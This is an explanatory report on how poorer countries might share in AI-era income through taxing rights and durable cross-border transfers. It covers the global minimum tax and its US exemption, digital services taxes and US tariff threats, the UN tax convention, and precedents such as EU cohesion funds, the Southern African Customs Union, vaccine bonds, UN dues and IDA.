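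The OECD estimated in 2024 that the minimum tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year worldwide. In 2021, Oxfam predicted that less than 3% of the money would go to the world's poorest countries, but governments later gave the host country the first claim to the tax. Poorer countries benefit from that change if they use their claim.

### The exemption for American companies

In the spring of 2025 the US Congress considered a provision, Section 899, to raise taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair to American companies. In June the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from most of the minimum tax, and Congress dropped the provision, according to VATupdate's *Current status of digital services taxes* (2025). On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 members of its wider tax forum had accepted the exemption. The exemption rests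 on the view that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits enough, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

For financial years starting in 2026 or later, groups with an American parent no longer face the rules that let the parent's country or third countries collect the difference. They still owe domestic top-up taxes where they earn their profits, according to RSM US's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*. Any country with suitable taxes of its own can qualify for the exemption, but RSM notes that only the United States did when the exemption was announced. The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* says the members will review the arrangement in 2029.

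Suppose an American AI company reports $1 billion of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5% and has no top-up tax. Before the exemption, other countries where the company operated could have collected the missing $100 million. Now only the American minimum tax applies. It combines profits from all foreign countries, so high taxes in one can make up for low taxes in another.

Poorer countries would have received little of that $100 million directly, because the rule divided it according to where a group had staff and physical assets. Kenya had not adopted the rule at all. The indirect loss may be larger, since American companies again have more reason to move profits from countries like Kenya to tax havens. The package does protect developing countries' first claim on income earned within their borders, as OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* stresses,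 but that claim is worth less if companies can report the income elsewhere.

### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

While the OECD talks dragged on, many governments taxed digital companies on their own. A digital services tax takes a few per cent of a company's local sales of services such as advertising and online marketplaces. A withholding tax reaches similar income by making the customer or a bank deduct the tax before the money goes abroad. Courts often limit what withholding covers. After Kenya's revenue authority lost several cases about payments to card networks, parliament rewrote the definitions in 2026, according to EY's *Kenya Finance Act 2026* (2026).

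American governments of both parties have opposed digital services taxes because most of the companies paying them are American. In 2020, the United States began investigating ten enacted or planned taxes of this kind. It later proposed tariffs of up to 25% on $880 million of goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tariff threat on five countries lifted in digital tax dispute*). It dropped the tariffs in 2021, when those countries agreed to end their taxes once Pillar One took effect.

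With Pillar One stalled, the threats returned. In June 2026 Trump promised a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, even one with a trade deal, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). More than a dozen countries had such a tax by then. The following month the United States put a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists digital trade among the reasons, along with ethanol and illegal logging. TaxProf Blog (2026) suggests that the June threat was mostly noise, but notes that such talk is "neither new nor particularly partisan". The threats may therefore continue under a different president.

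Governments have responded in different ways:

| Country | What it did |
|---|---|
| Canada | Said in June 2025 that it would repeal its 3% tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks |
| India | Ended a 2% tax in August 2024 and a 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025 |
| Pakistan | Exempted foreign sellers from a new 5% tax in July 2025, during trade talks |
| Kenya | Replaced its 1.5% tax in December 2024 with the presence tax, at twice the rate |
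| Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Liechtenstein, Switzerland | Promised the United States in November 2025 not to introduce one |
| Britain | Kept its 2% tax when it made a trade deal in May 2025 |

Bloomberg Tax's *US Ramps Up Digital Services Tax Fight Through Fresh Trade Deals* (2025) reports the November promises and adds that Argentina signed a similar trade framework without making such a promise. Countries that give up a tax may at least get something in return, which countries that lose aid usually don't. Experts told Moroses (2026), in *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals*, that they expected countries to trade their taxes for lower tariffs.

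### The UN tax convention

African governments wanted to move the talks to the UN, where every country has a vote. Nigeria, on behalf of the African countries, proposed beginning work on a tax convention. In November 2023, 125 countries supported the proposal and 48, mostly rich ones, opposed it. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved the mandate by 119 votes to 9, with 43 countries, including the EU's members, abstaining. Eight of the nine opponents were high-income countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and the ninth was Argentina, an upper-middle-income country.

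The mandate is for a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and the other on resolving disputes. The United States walked out of the talks at the first meeting, in February 2025, and urged others to follow, but none did. The sixth round opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Bajpai reports that three more rounds will follow in 2027, before negotiators submit the texts to the General Assembly that September.

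The services protocol matters most for AI. *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), from the Canadian research institute IISD, describes a draft with a specific rule for automated digital services. The rule ranks the possible links between a sale and a country to decide which country may tax the income. Both richer and poorer countries seemed to like this approach in August, though they disagreed about which links should come first.

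They also disagreed about what to tax. Many poorer countries want to tax sales, because a tax office can check what customers paid much more easily than a foreign company's costs. Many OECD members find a tax on sales unacceptable and want to tax profit. The draft offered a version based on "a reasonable allocation of profits", which Switzerland and France called unworkable and Kenya called open to abuse.

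Negotiators can decide by majority if they fail to reach consensus, so poorer countries could probably win a vote on the text. But a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page the campaign group updates during the talks, reports that Ireland, speaking for the EU in Nairobi, asked for optional protocols and for any duty to change existing commitments to apply only to countries that explicitly accept it. If Britain took the same option, its treaty with Kenya would still protect an AI company selling from London.

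Without American ratification, the convention would not stop the United States from retaliating either. It could still help by having dozens of countries introduce the same tax at the same time. Washington found it easy to pressure Canada alone, but high tariffs on half the world would cost American shoppers a lot.

### Would taxing rights last longer than aid?

The best argument for taxing rights is that the country receiving the money also collects it. Kenya could do nothing when the United States paused its aid in 2025, but no American official can stop Kenya's presence tax that way, because only Kenya's parliament or courts can end it. The revenue would also grow with AI sales without new pledges, whereas donors give a smaller share of their income than they did in 1960.

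But Canada's experience shows that a foreign government can pressure a country into dropping a tax. Canada is rich, but it sells about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, and it gave in within two days. Lesotho's garment factories would be even more exposed. A country that sells little to the United States has less to fear from tariffs, though it may still depend on American aid or security. Under the definitions used for aid, a digital tax is therefore only partly durable, because it can survive a donor's change of mood but perhaps not a determined threat.

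Weak tax offices are a smaller problem than they might seem. African countries collect an average of about 16% of GDP in tax, compared with 34% in the OECD, and few have enough specialists to argue with a multinational about the value of its software. A tax on sales avoids that argument. Business Daily's *KRA nets Sh2.3bn from tech giants without local units* reported only 454 foreign digital companies paying in Kenya by August 2025, far fewer than the country's millions of small traders. If a company refuses to pay, the draft rules let the revenue authority order banks or customers to deduct the tax. Outside help can also be very cheap. Tax Inspectors Without Borders, an OECD and UNDP programme that lends experienced auditors to poorer countries, has helped them collect more than $2 billion.

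*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a model of the American economy to estimate how productive AI would have to become to fund payments worth 11% of GDP. If the government collected about 15% of AI income, AI would have to be five to seven times as productive as today's automation. If it collected a third, AI would need to be only about three times as productive. But a poorer country can't raise its share like this when the income belongs to foreign companies and most of it comes from customers elsewhere.

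The revenue from a tax on local sales is limited by how much local people spend. If the average person in Malawi spent 1% of their income on foreign AI services, that would be $6 a year, and a 3% tax would raise 18 cents per person. Even a tax ten times as high would raise only $1.80. Low spending is a more serious limit than weak administration, and it is most severe in the countries that would need transfers most. Brazil, India and perhaps Kenya have markets large enough for taxing rights to matter.

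Companies can also pass the tax on to customers or leave the market. Google adds 2% to the price of advertising shown in Britain, the same rate as the British tax, so British businesses bear part of the burden. In 2023 Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. The Canadian law was not a tax, but a company could respond to a high tax on AI by withdrawing its services, and leaving a small market would cost it very little.

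Few companies would give up profitable customers to avoid a tax of 3% of sales, and a competitor might take the customers of any that did. The danger of a company leaving would be greater if only one company sold something that hospitals, schools and government offices could no longer do without. That company would have the largest profits to tax and could also make the most convincing threat to leave.

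## Transfers between countries that have lasted

A tax on AI sales can't raise much where people have little to spend, so the poorest countries might still need money from abroad. Some countries have received such money dependably for decades. South Africa has shared customs revenue with its neighbours since 1910, and richer members of the EU have helped pay for roads and sewers in poorer ones since the 1970s. The table lists these and other long-running arrangements, a few of which are weaker than they look.

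| Arrangement | Started | Legal basis | What the payers get | How a payer could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU cohesion spending | 1975 | EU treaties and seven-year budgets | A large common market | Leave the EU, or win over every member at the next budget |
| Southern African Customs Union | 1910 | Treaty | A protected market next door | Leave the union |
| US Compacts of Free Association | 1986 | International agreements and US law | Exclusive military access | Break the agreements, or let the payments expire |
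| Vaccine bonds | 2006 | Binding pledges lasting many years | Vaccines now, payment later | Default |
| French airline ticket levy | 2006 | French tax law | Very little | Pass an ordinary budget law |
| UN dues | 1946 | UN Charter | A vote and some influence | Fall into arrears |
| World Bank fund for poor countries (IDA) | 1960 | Pledges about every three years | Influence over the fund | Pledge nothing |

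### EU cohesion spending

Cohesion spending is the part of the EU budget meant to help poorer regions catch up. It pays for things like motorways, water treatment and job training. The budget framework runs for seven years and needs every member's approval. Each country pays mainly in proportion to its gross national income (GNI), up to a limit that every member must ratify. For 2021 to 2027 the limit is 1.4% of GNI, as Stráský notes in a paper for the OECD, but the EU usually spends about 1%.

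A formula determines most of what each region gets. Regions with GDP per person below 75% of the EU average get the most, and for them the calculation starts like this:

Yearly allocation = population × (EU average GDP per person − the region's GDP per person) × rate

In the poorest member countries, the current rate is just under 3%. A region of a million people whose GDP per person is €10,000 below the average starts with a little less than €300 million a year. The EU then adjusts the figure for things like unemployment and caps each country's total.

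In 2023, Croatia's net receipts from the EU were over 4% of its gross national income (GNI), the highest share of any member, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The largest net payers on the same measure were the Netherlands, Ireland and Germany, each at just under 0.7%. That is almost exactly the share the UN asks rich countries to give in aid, a target Ireland has never met. Latvia had the highest net receipts in the Bundesbank's 2024 figures, at 3.5%. These balances also include farm subsidies and grants from a recovery fund financed by EU borrowing. Cohesion spending alone varies a lot from year to year. It fell by almost 40% in 2024 because countries requested less of the money available to them, according to the Bundesbank.

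Germany was the largest net payer into the EU budget in 2024, at €13.1 billion, followed by France at €4.8 billion and Italy at €1.6 billion, according to Eunews' *EU budget* (2025). Poland has gained the most over the years. It received €261 billion between joining in 2004 and March 2024 and paid in €85.8 billion, a minister said in TVP World's *Poland has received €261 billion from EU since 2004, says minister*. That is a net gain of nearly €9 billion a year.

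Malawi has often received more aid, relative to the size of its economy, than Poland has received from the EU. But Malawi's aid has been less predictable. Its clinics lost American funding within weeks, whereas the EU budgets its funds over seven years, which gives a Polish region time to plan a railway.

The money also seems to have helped. *Going NUTS* (2010), by Sascha Becker, Peter Egger and Maximilian von Ehrlich, compared regions near the 75% line. GDP per person grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster in regions that qualified for the most generous funding, though employment grew no faster.

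### Why the payers agreed, and how one left

The EU's richer members agreed to pay as part of a bargain. In the 1980s they wanted a single market, in which companies could sell across the bloc without barriers. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland worried that their companies would lose to stronger competitors. In 1988 the members agreed to double the funds for poorer regions, and four years later Spain secured another fund in the treaty that created the single currency. Norway isn't a member, but it pays several hundred million euros a year towards poorer EU countries as part of its deal for access to the market.

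Countries that receive EU money can also veto the seven-year budget, a power that aid recipients lack. Poland and Hungary used it in November 2020 to oppose a new rule that would let the EU withhold money from governments that tolerated corruption or undermined the courts. Their veto held up €1.8 trillion, including pandemic recovery money that Italy and Spain badly needed. Within four weeks the other members promised not to apply the rule until the EU's top court had reviewed it, and Poland and Hungary dropped their veto.

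The court upheld the rule in 2022. That December the other governments suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion money over corruption in public contracts, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, held back most of the rest under separate conditions. A year later the Commission released about €10 billion, the day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament suspected a payoff and sued the Commission. At the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion because it had not met the conditions in time.

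So a country can lose money allocated to it by formula, and its veto can help it recover some of that money. But suspending Hungary's EU funds required a legal procedure and a vote by a large majority of the other governments, whereas American officials could cancel most of USAID's programmes without either.

EU law binds the countries that pay, too. A member that pays late owes interest, and the Commission can take it to court. In March 2022 the EU's top court ruled that Britain had let importers undervalue Chinese clothes and shoes for years, costing the EU budget a lot of customs revenue. Britain finished paying about £2.3 billion in early 2023, three years after it left the EU.

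The surest way for a country to stop paying into the EU budget is to leave the EU, as Britain did. Britain had been one of the largest net payers, at a little under half a per cent of its GDP, and the cost of membership was central to the campaign to leave. Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain still has to pay its share of what the EU had committed to spend while Britain was a member, which the Treasury has put at about £30 billion in total. Britain's official budget forecaster assumes that leaving will make the economy about 4% less productive in the long run, so Britain probably lost several times as much as it saved. A majority voted to leave anyway, which shows that the high cost of leaving doesn't guarantee that a country will keep paying, though it makes stopping less likely.

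The transfers continued after Britain left. The other 27 members agreed on a new seven-year budget plus the recovery fund. A system with many payers can survive the loss of a big one, unlike a clinic that depends on one donor.

The transfers are most vulnerable every seven years, when EU members renegotiate the amounts. In July 2025 the Commission proposed merging cohesion money with farm subsidies from 2028, and many regional governments fear they will get less. The EU is also an easy case in one respect, because even its poorest members now count as high-income countries.

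### The Southern African Customs Union

Lesotho is far poorer than any EU member, and it depends much more on a transfer of this kind. It belongs to the Southern African Customs Union (SACU) with Botswana, Eswatini, Namibia and South Africa. The five countries trade with each other free of tariffs and charge the same tariffs on goods from elsewhere. They pool their customs duties, along with excise duties on things like fuel, beer and tobacco, and divide the money by a formula. An annex to the SACU agreement of 2002 sets out the details:

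- Customs duties go to each country in proportion to its imports from the other members.
- Most of the excise duties, about 85%, go to each country in proportion to its GDP.
- The rest of the excise duties go out in roughly equal shares, with a little more for poorer members.

Most of the redistribution comes from the rule on customs duties. If the pool contains 50 billion rand of customs duties and Lesotho accounts for 10% of imports within the union, it gets 5 billion rand. Lesotho produces only about half a per cent of the union's GDP, so it would get about 250 million if the countries divided customs duties by GDP as well. The rule can reasonably be justified as some compensation to Lesotho's government, because tariffs on foreign goods let South African factories charge shoppers in Lesotho more.

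An older paper, *Public Health Expenditure Implications*, reports that the four smaller members of the Southern African Customs Union (SACU) received nearly half of its revenue pool, though they produced less than 10% of its GDP. Codera's *SACU payments from SA* reports that Lesotho and Eswatini have received almost 40% of their government revenue from the pool since 2010.

South Africa's National Treasury expects to pay the other members of the Southern African Customs Union (SACU) 78.4 billion rand in the 2026/27 budget year, or 3.7% of its tax revenue. That is a little under 1% of the union's GDP, which SACU puts at 8.08 trillion rand for 2024. OECD donors gave 0.26% of their income as aid in 2025, and most of them are much richer than South Africa. The comparison overstates how much South Africa gives, because some of the 78.4 billion is duty on goods that people in the smaller countries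 bought, and their governments could collect part of it themselves if the union ended. Even so, a middle-income country is probably giving its neighbours a larger share of its income than most rich countries give to all developing countries.

South Africa gets something in return. It sells its neighbours far more than it buys from them, and in practice it sets the union's tariffs to suit its own industries. Under apartheid, when much of the world shunned South Africa, the payments also gave it influence over nearby governments. Its governments since then have complained about the cost, but changing the formula requires all five members to agree, and the smaller ones have little reason to. South Africa could leave the union, but if that bankrupted Lesotho, which it surrounds, South Africa would soon have to deal with the consequences.

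The formula guarantees each country a share of the pool but not an amount. South Africa pays out the money based on forecasts, and the members correct any errors two years later, according to the South African Reserve Bank. If trade is weaker than forecast, a country may have to return money while its economy is struggling. Eswatini's receipts fell by 20.4% in 2025/26, or 2.66 billion emalangeni (about $150 million), according to Eswatini Financial Times' *SACU revenue declines by 20.4%, E2.66 billion shortfall in 2025/26*. The government had set up a reserve fund for such years in 2023, but the fund held slightly less than the shortfall. The receipts remain Eswatini's largest source of revenue. The finance minister called them "volatile and externally determined" in Swazi Daily News' *Eswatini projects E10.4 Bln in SACU receipts*.

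Lesotho is in a similar position. The Government of Lesotho's *2026/27 Budget Speech* (2026) forecasts fairly stable receipts because South Africa's economy is recovering, but describes the recovery as "stabilising rather than transformative". The payments have kept Lesotho and Eswatini running through independence, apartheid and several recessions, but both countries are still poor. Deaton's worry about aid also applies here, because Eswatini is an absolute monarchy whose government gets its share of the pool whether or not it listens to its people. Botswana became much richer while drawing on the same pool, but it also had diamonds and was better governed.

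### Money for military access

The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau have about 200,000 people between them. The Congressional Research Service notes that they cover a maritime area larger than the continental United States. Under the Compacts of Free Association, the United States can use their territory for defence and keep other countries' armed forces out. In return, it helps to fund their governments and lets their citizens live and work in America.

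The latest agreements provide $7.1 billion over 20 years to three countries with a combined GDP of $880 million a year, according to E&E News' *US gives billions to island nations tackling climate and China*. Spread evenly, that is about 40% of their GDP each year, or nearly $1,800 per person. The yearly amount is roughly what the United States used to give Malawi, which has about a hundred times as many people.

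U.S. Congress (2024) approved the agreements and provided the money for all 20 years in the same law, so the islands don't have to wait for a vote every year. Some of the money goes into trust funds, which can keep paying after the grants end. But the previous payments to Micronesia and the Marshall Islands ended in September 2023, and Congress did not approve new ones until the following March. Radio Free Asia's *Renewal of close US ties good for regional security, Micronesian leaders say* reports that budget fights left the islands unsure when the funds would come. Palau signed an earlier deal in September 2010 and didn't get full funding for it until 2018.

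American interest in the Pacific grew during those years as China became more active there, and the 2023 terms were far more generous than the old ones. The islands can probably expect good terms as long as the United States and China compete for influence there. If that competition ended before 2043, the islands would be in a weak position, because the economic assistance expires that year while most of the defence provisions continue.

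### Vaccine bonds

A donor can also make a payment hard to stop by signing a binding contract and letting someone borrow against it. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) borrows against such contracts to fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran purchasing for COVAX.

Suppose a government signs a contract to pay $50 million a year for 20 years. IFFIm sells bonds to investors, gives the proceeds to Gavi for vaccines and repays the investors as the government's money arrives. The payments total $1 billion, but at 4% interest they are worth about $680 million today, and the other $320 million or so covers the cost of borrowing. Getting the money early can easily be worth that cost when the vaccines prevent a disease that kills small children.

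As of April 2026, 11 governments had made binding pledges to IFFIm worth about $9.7 billion, to be paid through 2037 (IFFIm, 2026). IFFIm has provided $6.6 billion to Gavi, about 17% of Gavi's funding, according to *IFFIm Chair Report* (Baker, 2026). Baker, who chairs IFFIm, credits the money with immunising more than 265 million additional children.

A government that stopped paying IFFIm would break a contract that bondholders rely on, and the same kind of investors buy that government's own debt. Britain, the largest sponsor, cut its aid budget sharply in 2021 but still had to make its IFFIm payments. The United States instead supported Gavi through ordinary grants. At a fundraising conference in June 2025, its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew that support until Gavi had "re-earned the public trust", according to GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay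 hands reins to Baker*.

Binding pledges have drawbacks, though. Gavi can't spend the same money again in the 2030s, and new pledges depend on goodwill like any others. Binding pledges also don't protect the rest of the aid budget. When a government has to honour its vaccine pledges from a shrinking aid budget, it makes deeper cuts to other aid.

### Earmarked charges

Some funds get their money from a charge on a particular activity, so no parliament has to vote on each payment. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for things like sea defences in developing countries, started this way under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. Companies in rich countries could meet part of their emissions limits by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. The fund automatically received 2% of the credits from most projects and sold them.

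The credits sold for more than €10 each in early 2011 and for less than €1 by the end of 2012, because Europe had too many credits and little demand for them. The fund raised a little over $200 million from its share and has since relied mostly on voluntary contributions. The Paris climate agreement gives it 5% of the credits from a new market, but that income will also depend on the price of credits.

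France has charged a levy on airline tickets since 2006, mainly to fund Unitaid, an agency that makes treatments for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to get. An economy passenger paid €1 for a flight within Europe and €4 for a longer one. Hardly anyone notices €1 on a plane ticket, and in Unitaid's early years France supplied over half of its money. But a tax that is easy to collect is also useful for a government's own budget. In 2025 France raised the levy on economy flights within Europe from €2.63 to €7.40 to help close its deficit. The same year, with no treaty to prevent it, France stopped sending the levy's proceeds automatically to its development fund, which now gets its money through the ordinary aid budget.

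The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a stronger rule. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast owes a share of the output to an international authority, which must distribute it fairly, with special attention to the poorest countries. The country owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site, then 1% in the sixth year, rising by one percentage point a year to 7% from the twelfth. A country producing $2 billion of oil a year at such a site would eventually owe $140 million a year. Developing countries that are net importers of the mineral they extract pay nothing.

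Nobody has paid anything yet, because no country has begun commercial production that far out. An oil project off Newfoundland could be the first to start. Governments probably found it easy to promise a share of this income because none of them had any yet.

Rich countries were less generous about the deep seabed outside any country's territory, where companies already hoped to mine. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would have made those companies share their technology with poorer countries. The United States and most other rich countries refused to join on those terms. A new agreement in 1994 removed that duty, but the United States has still not joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters.

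### What happens when a country doesn't pay its UN dues

Every UN member owes *assessed contributions*, payments set by a formula based mainly on national income. Most of the money goes to staff and peacekeeping rather than to poorer countries' budgets, but the dues show how far a legal duty can make a powerful country pay. The United States owes 22% of the $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026, or about $760 million, and 26.15% of the peacekeeping budget. In 1994 Congress capped US peacekeeping payments at 25% of that budget, so the debt grows even in years when the United States pays everything its own law allows.

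The United States owed the United Nations $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). In April it owed 73% of all unpaid regular dues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). The United States disputes the total. It is deliberately withholding only about $153 million of the money, which is for bodies it objects to, such as the Human Rights Council.

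UN dues are payable within 30 days, but NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations* (2024) points out that there is no penalty for paying late until a country is very far behind. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. The Assembly can make an exception if the country failed to pay for reasons beyond its control. This is a mild punishment for the United States, which would lose one vote out of 193 and keep its veto in the Security Council.

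Eugene Chen, a former UN official who blogs as casquebleu, calculated in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025) that the United States would lose its vote in 2027 unless it paid around $1 billion, and he thought such a payment highly unlikely. But in September 2026 it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman quoted by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) said the country's 2027 vote was no longer at risk.

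The threat may not have been the reason for the payment, which the administration had not explained when KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* reported the plan in August. But the United States was also close to losing its vote in the late 1990s, when Congress agreed to pay much of the debt in return for reforms, including a cut in the American share of the regular budget. Even a mild sanction may therefore get a powerful debtor to pay, though only enough to avoid it.

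Most countries pay, and by mid-August 2026, 129 of the 193 members had paid their regular dues for the year in full. Unpaid dues remain a debt that a later government may settle, whereas a clinic whose aid grant is cancelled has no debt to collect.

### A voluntary fund that has lasted since 1960

The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, is good evidence that arrangements can last without being binding. Its donors decide for themselves how much to give. They meet about every three years to pledge new money, and have now held 21 of these rounds, called *replenishments*. IDA committed $40 billion in the budget year ending June 2026, and 76 countries currently qualify for its help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*.

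IDA has survived partly because countries repay their loans and IDA lends the money again. According to the Center for Global Development, it also receives some of the profits from the World Bank's ordinary lending and has sold bonds since 2018. In the latest round, donors pledged about $24 billion towards a package of about $100 billion. If all donors stopped giving, IDA would have to shrink and offer fewer grants, but it could keep lending for years.

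The donors also put pressure on each other, because they negotiate their pledges together and can see who is giving less than before. When the United States fell behind on its payments in the 1990s, the other donors set up a temporary fund and barred American companies from bidding for the contracts the fund paid for. Donors have selfish reasons to like IDA too, since each dollar they give supports about four dollars of lending and gives them a say in how poor countries use the money.

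The American contribution is still unreliable. President Biden pledged $4 billion to the latest round, and the Trump administration lowered this to $3.2 billion. *Twenty-first replenishment*, in the U.S. Code, authorizes the contribution "subject to obtaining the necessary appropriations", so Congress still has to provide the money. For the 2027 budget year, the U.S. Treasury requests $866.7 million in *Treasury International Programs*. The House of Representatives' bill would provide only about $500 million, according to *How will appropriators support U.S. commitments to the MDBs in FY27?* by the Bank Information Center, an advocacy group. The group says $1.067 billion is needed to keep the pledge on schedule.

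Still, IDA has lasted 66 years, while many of its donors changed governments a dozen times or more. The amounts are modest. The countries that qualify have nearly two billion people, so $40 billion a year comes to about $20 per person, much of it in loans that the countries must repay.

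## How far the past predicts a much richer world

Rich countries have promised poorer ones money, medicine, market access and taxing rights, in forms ranging from a summit statement to a treaty. The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Promise | Legal form | Delivery | Who gained | Cost to the giver of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid target | 0.7% of income | UN resolution | 0.26% in 2025 | Recipients, some donor interests | Almost nothing |
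| PEPFAR | $15 billion over five years | US law, yearly budgets | More than $100 billion so far | Almost only recipients | Very little |
| Debt relief (HIPC, MDRI) | Cancellation after reforms | Agreements with each country | More than $100 billion, often years late | Mostly debtors | Can't be reversed |
| Textile quotas | Abolition by 2005 | WTO treaty | Yes, almost half of it at the last stage | Both sides | Retaliation |
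| AGOA | Duty-free access | US law with an expiry date | Yes, with a four-month lapse | Both sides | Very little |
| COVAX | Up to 2 billion doses in 2021 | Contracts and pledges | 957 million doses | Mostly recipients | Very little |
| Climate finance | $100 billion a year by 2020 | Summit statement | Two years late | Both sides | Almost nothing |
| Pillar One | Some taxing rights | Unratified treaty | Nothing | Nobody yet | Nothing |
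| EU cohesion spending | Amounts set by formula | Treaties, seven-year budgets | Yes, with some suspensions | Both sides | Leaving the EU |
| SACU | A share of the revenue pool | Treaty | Yes, but the amounts swing | Both sides | Leaving the union |
| Pacific compacts | $7.1 billion over 20 years | Agreements and US law | Yes, after a five-month gap | Both sides | Exclusive military access |
| Vaccine bonds | $9.7 billion | Binding contracts | $6.6 billion for Gavi so far | Mostly recipients | Default |
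| UN dues | Shares set by formula | UN Charter | United States $4.26 billion behind | All members | Eventually, a vote |

### What went with delivery

The most reliable arrangements gave each payer a definite amount to pay and a good reason to keep paying. The EU budget, the Southern African revenue pool, the Pacific compacts and the vaccine bonds all did this. The 0.7% target set an amount for each donor but no penalty for missing it. The climate promise set neither national shares nor penalties.

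Rich countries have sometimes kept up aid without a legal duty and broken commitments that were legally binding. PEPFAR, the US global HIV program, paid for treatment for more than twenty years although nothing forced Congress to renew it, and Sweden has kept its aid above 0.7% of national income for about half a century. But the United States is billions of dollars behind on dues it owes under the UN Charter, and its 2025 tariff on Lesotho broke limits it had accepted at the WTO. A legal duty seems to help most when the payer also has something to lose by ignoring it.

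Even where governments had a legal duty and delivered, the duty may not be why they delivered. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little they wouldn't have done anyway. The governments behind the vaccine bonds, for example, probably supported vaccines before they signed. The cases also aren't independent of each other, since the United States is involved in most of them and its politics explains many of the failures.

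Still, the record is a decent guide to how governments behave at today's incomes. How well it predicts their behaviour in a much richer world depends on why they have given so little.

### Can stinginess be measured?

*Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) tries to estimate how much rich countries care about foreigners. It first calculates how much a world government would redistribute if it cared about everyone equally.

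Their model covers 118 countries with 93% of the world's people. Everyone pays the same rate of tax on earnings and gets the same yearly grant:

Income after tax = grant + (1 − tax rate) × earnings

A higher tax rate pays for a bigger grant, but people work less when they keep less of what they earn. The government looks for the best balance between the two, counting an extra dollar as worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.

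Kopczuk and colleagues first modeled a world in which each country chose its own tax and kept the money at home. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone consumes the same amount and 1 if one person consumes everything. The world's coefficient was 0.69, almost exactly what it would be with no taxes. Taxes within a poor country like Ethiopia do little to reduce global inequality because very few of even its richest citizens are rich by American standards.

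With a single world tax, the coefficient fell to 0.25. The best tax rate was 62%, which paid for a grant of $3,112 a year, more than the average income in 73 countries. Someone earning $500 would end up with $3,302, and someone earning $50,000 would end up with $22,112. On average, each American would send $16,432 abroad.

In the model, people worked less than half as much as before, mostly because the grant let the poor work less, and people in the 25 richest countries were worse off. But by the model's standard, the world was still much better off overall. So the fact that taxes discourage work can't explain why rich countries transfer so little.

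In 1998 the United States gave $33 in aid per American, which was 0.10% of national income and about one five-hundredth of the amount in the model. In 2025 it gave $29.0 billion by the OECD's count, still about 0.1% of a much larger national income.

Kopczuk and colleagues then worked backwards from the lack of transfers. A government that cared about everyone equally would keep sending money abroad until another dollar did no more good there than at home. If it stops long before that point, it must be discounting the good done abroad:

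Implied weight on a foreigner = value placed on the foreigner's welfare × share of the money that arrives

With an American's weight set at 1, the implied weight was 0.16 for the average foreigner, 0.08 for a Pole, 0.0035 for an Indian and 0.0005 for an Ethiopian.

The weight on an Indian rises to 0.0235 if the government has a milder preference for equality, and falls to 0.0001 if it has a stronger one. A rough check that doesn't depend on this preference gives a similar result. American transport officials value preventing one death at home at more than $13 million, while PEPFAR has saved lives for about $4,000 each, a ratio of over 3,000 to 1. The comparison is a little unfair, since the $13 million is based on what Americans will pay to reduce risks to themselves, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the ratio close to 1.

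A low weight doesn't prove that voters are indifferent, because a voter who cares about Ethiopians but thinks officials will steal the money has the same implied weight as one who doesn't care at all. Actual waste can't explain much of the gap. Even if only 5% of aid reached Ethiopians, the value placed on their welfare would still be just 1/100. Voters' beliefs about aid may explain more. In polls by KFF, a health research group, Americans have guessed, on average, that foreign aid takes more than a quarter of the federal budget, when the true figure is about 1%. In one poll, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell by half once they heard the true figure.

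Free riding is another possible explanation, though probably a minor one. If Germany pays for a clinic in Malawi, Americans who care about Malawians get what they wanted at no cost, so each donor may give less than it would under a joint deal. But under the usual theory, the biggest country should give the largest share of its income, because no one else can make up for its absence. In 1998 the United States ranked last of 21 donors on this measure, and the most generous countries today are small.

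Better information could correct voters' mistakes, and a treaty with fixed national shares could stop free riding. Indifference would be harder to fix, but in a rich enough world it might matter much less.

### A tiny share of an enormous economy

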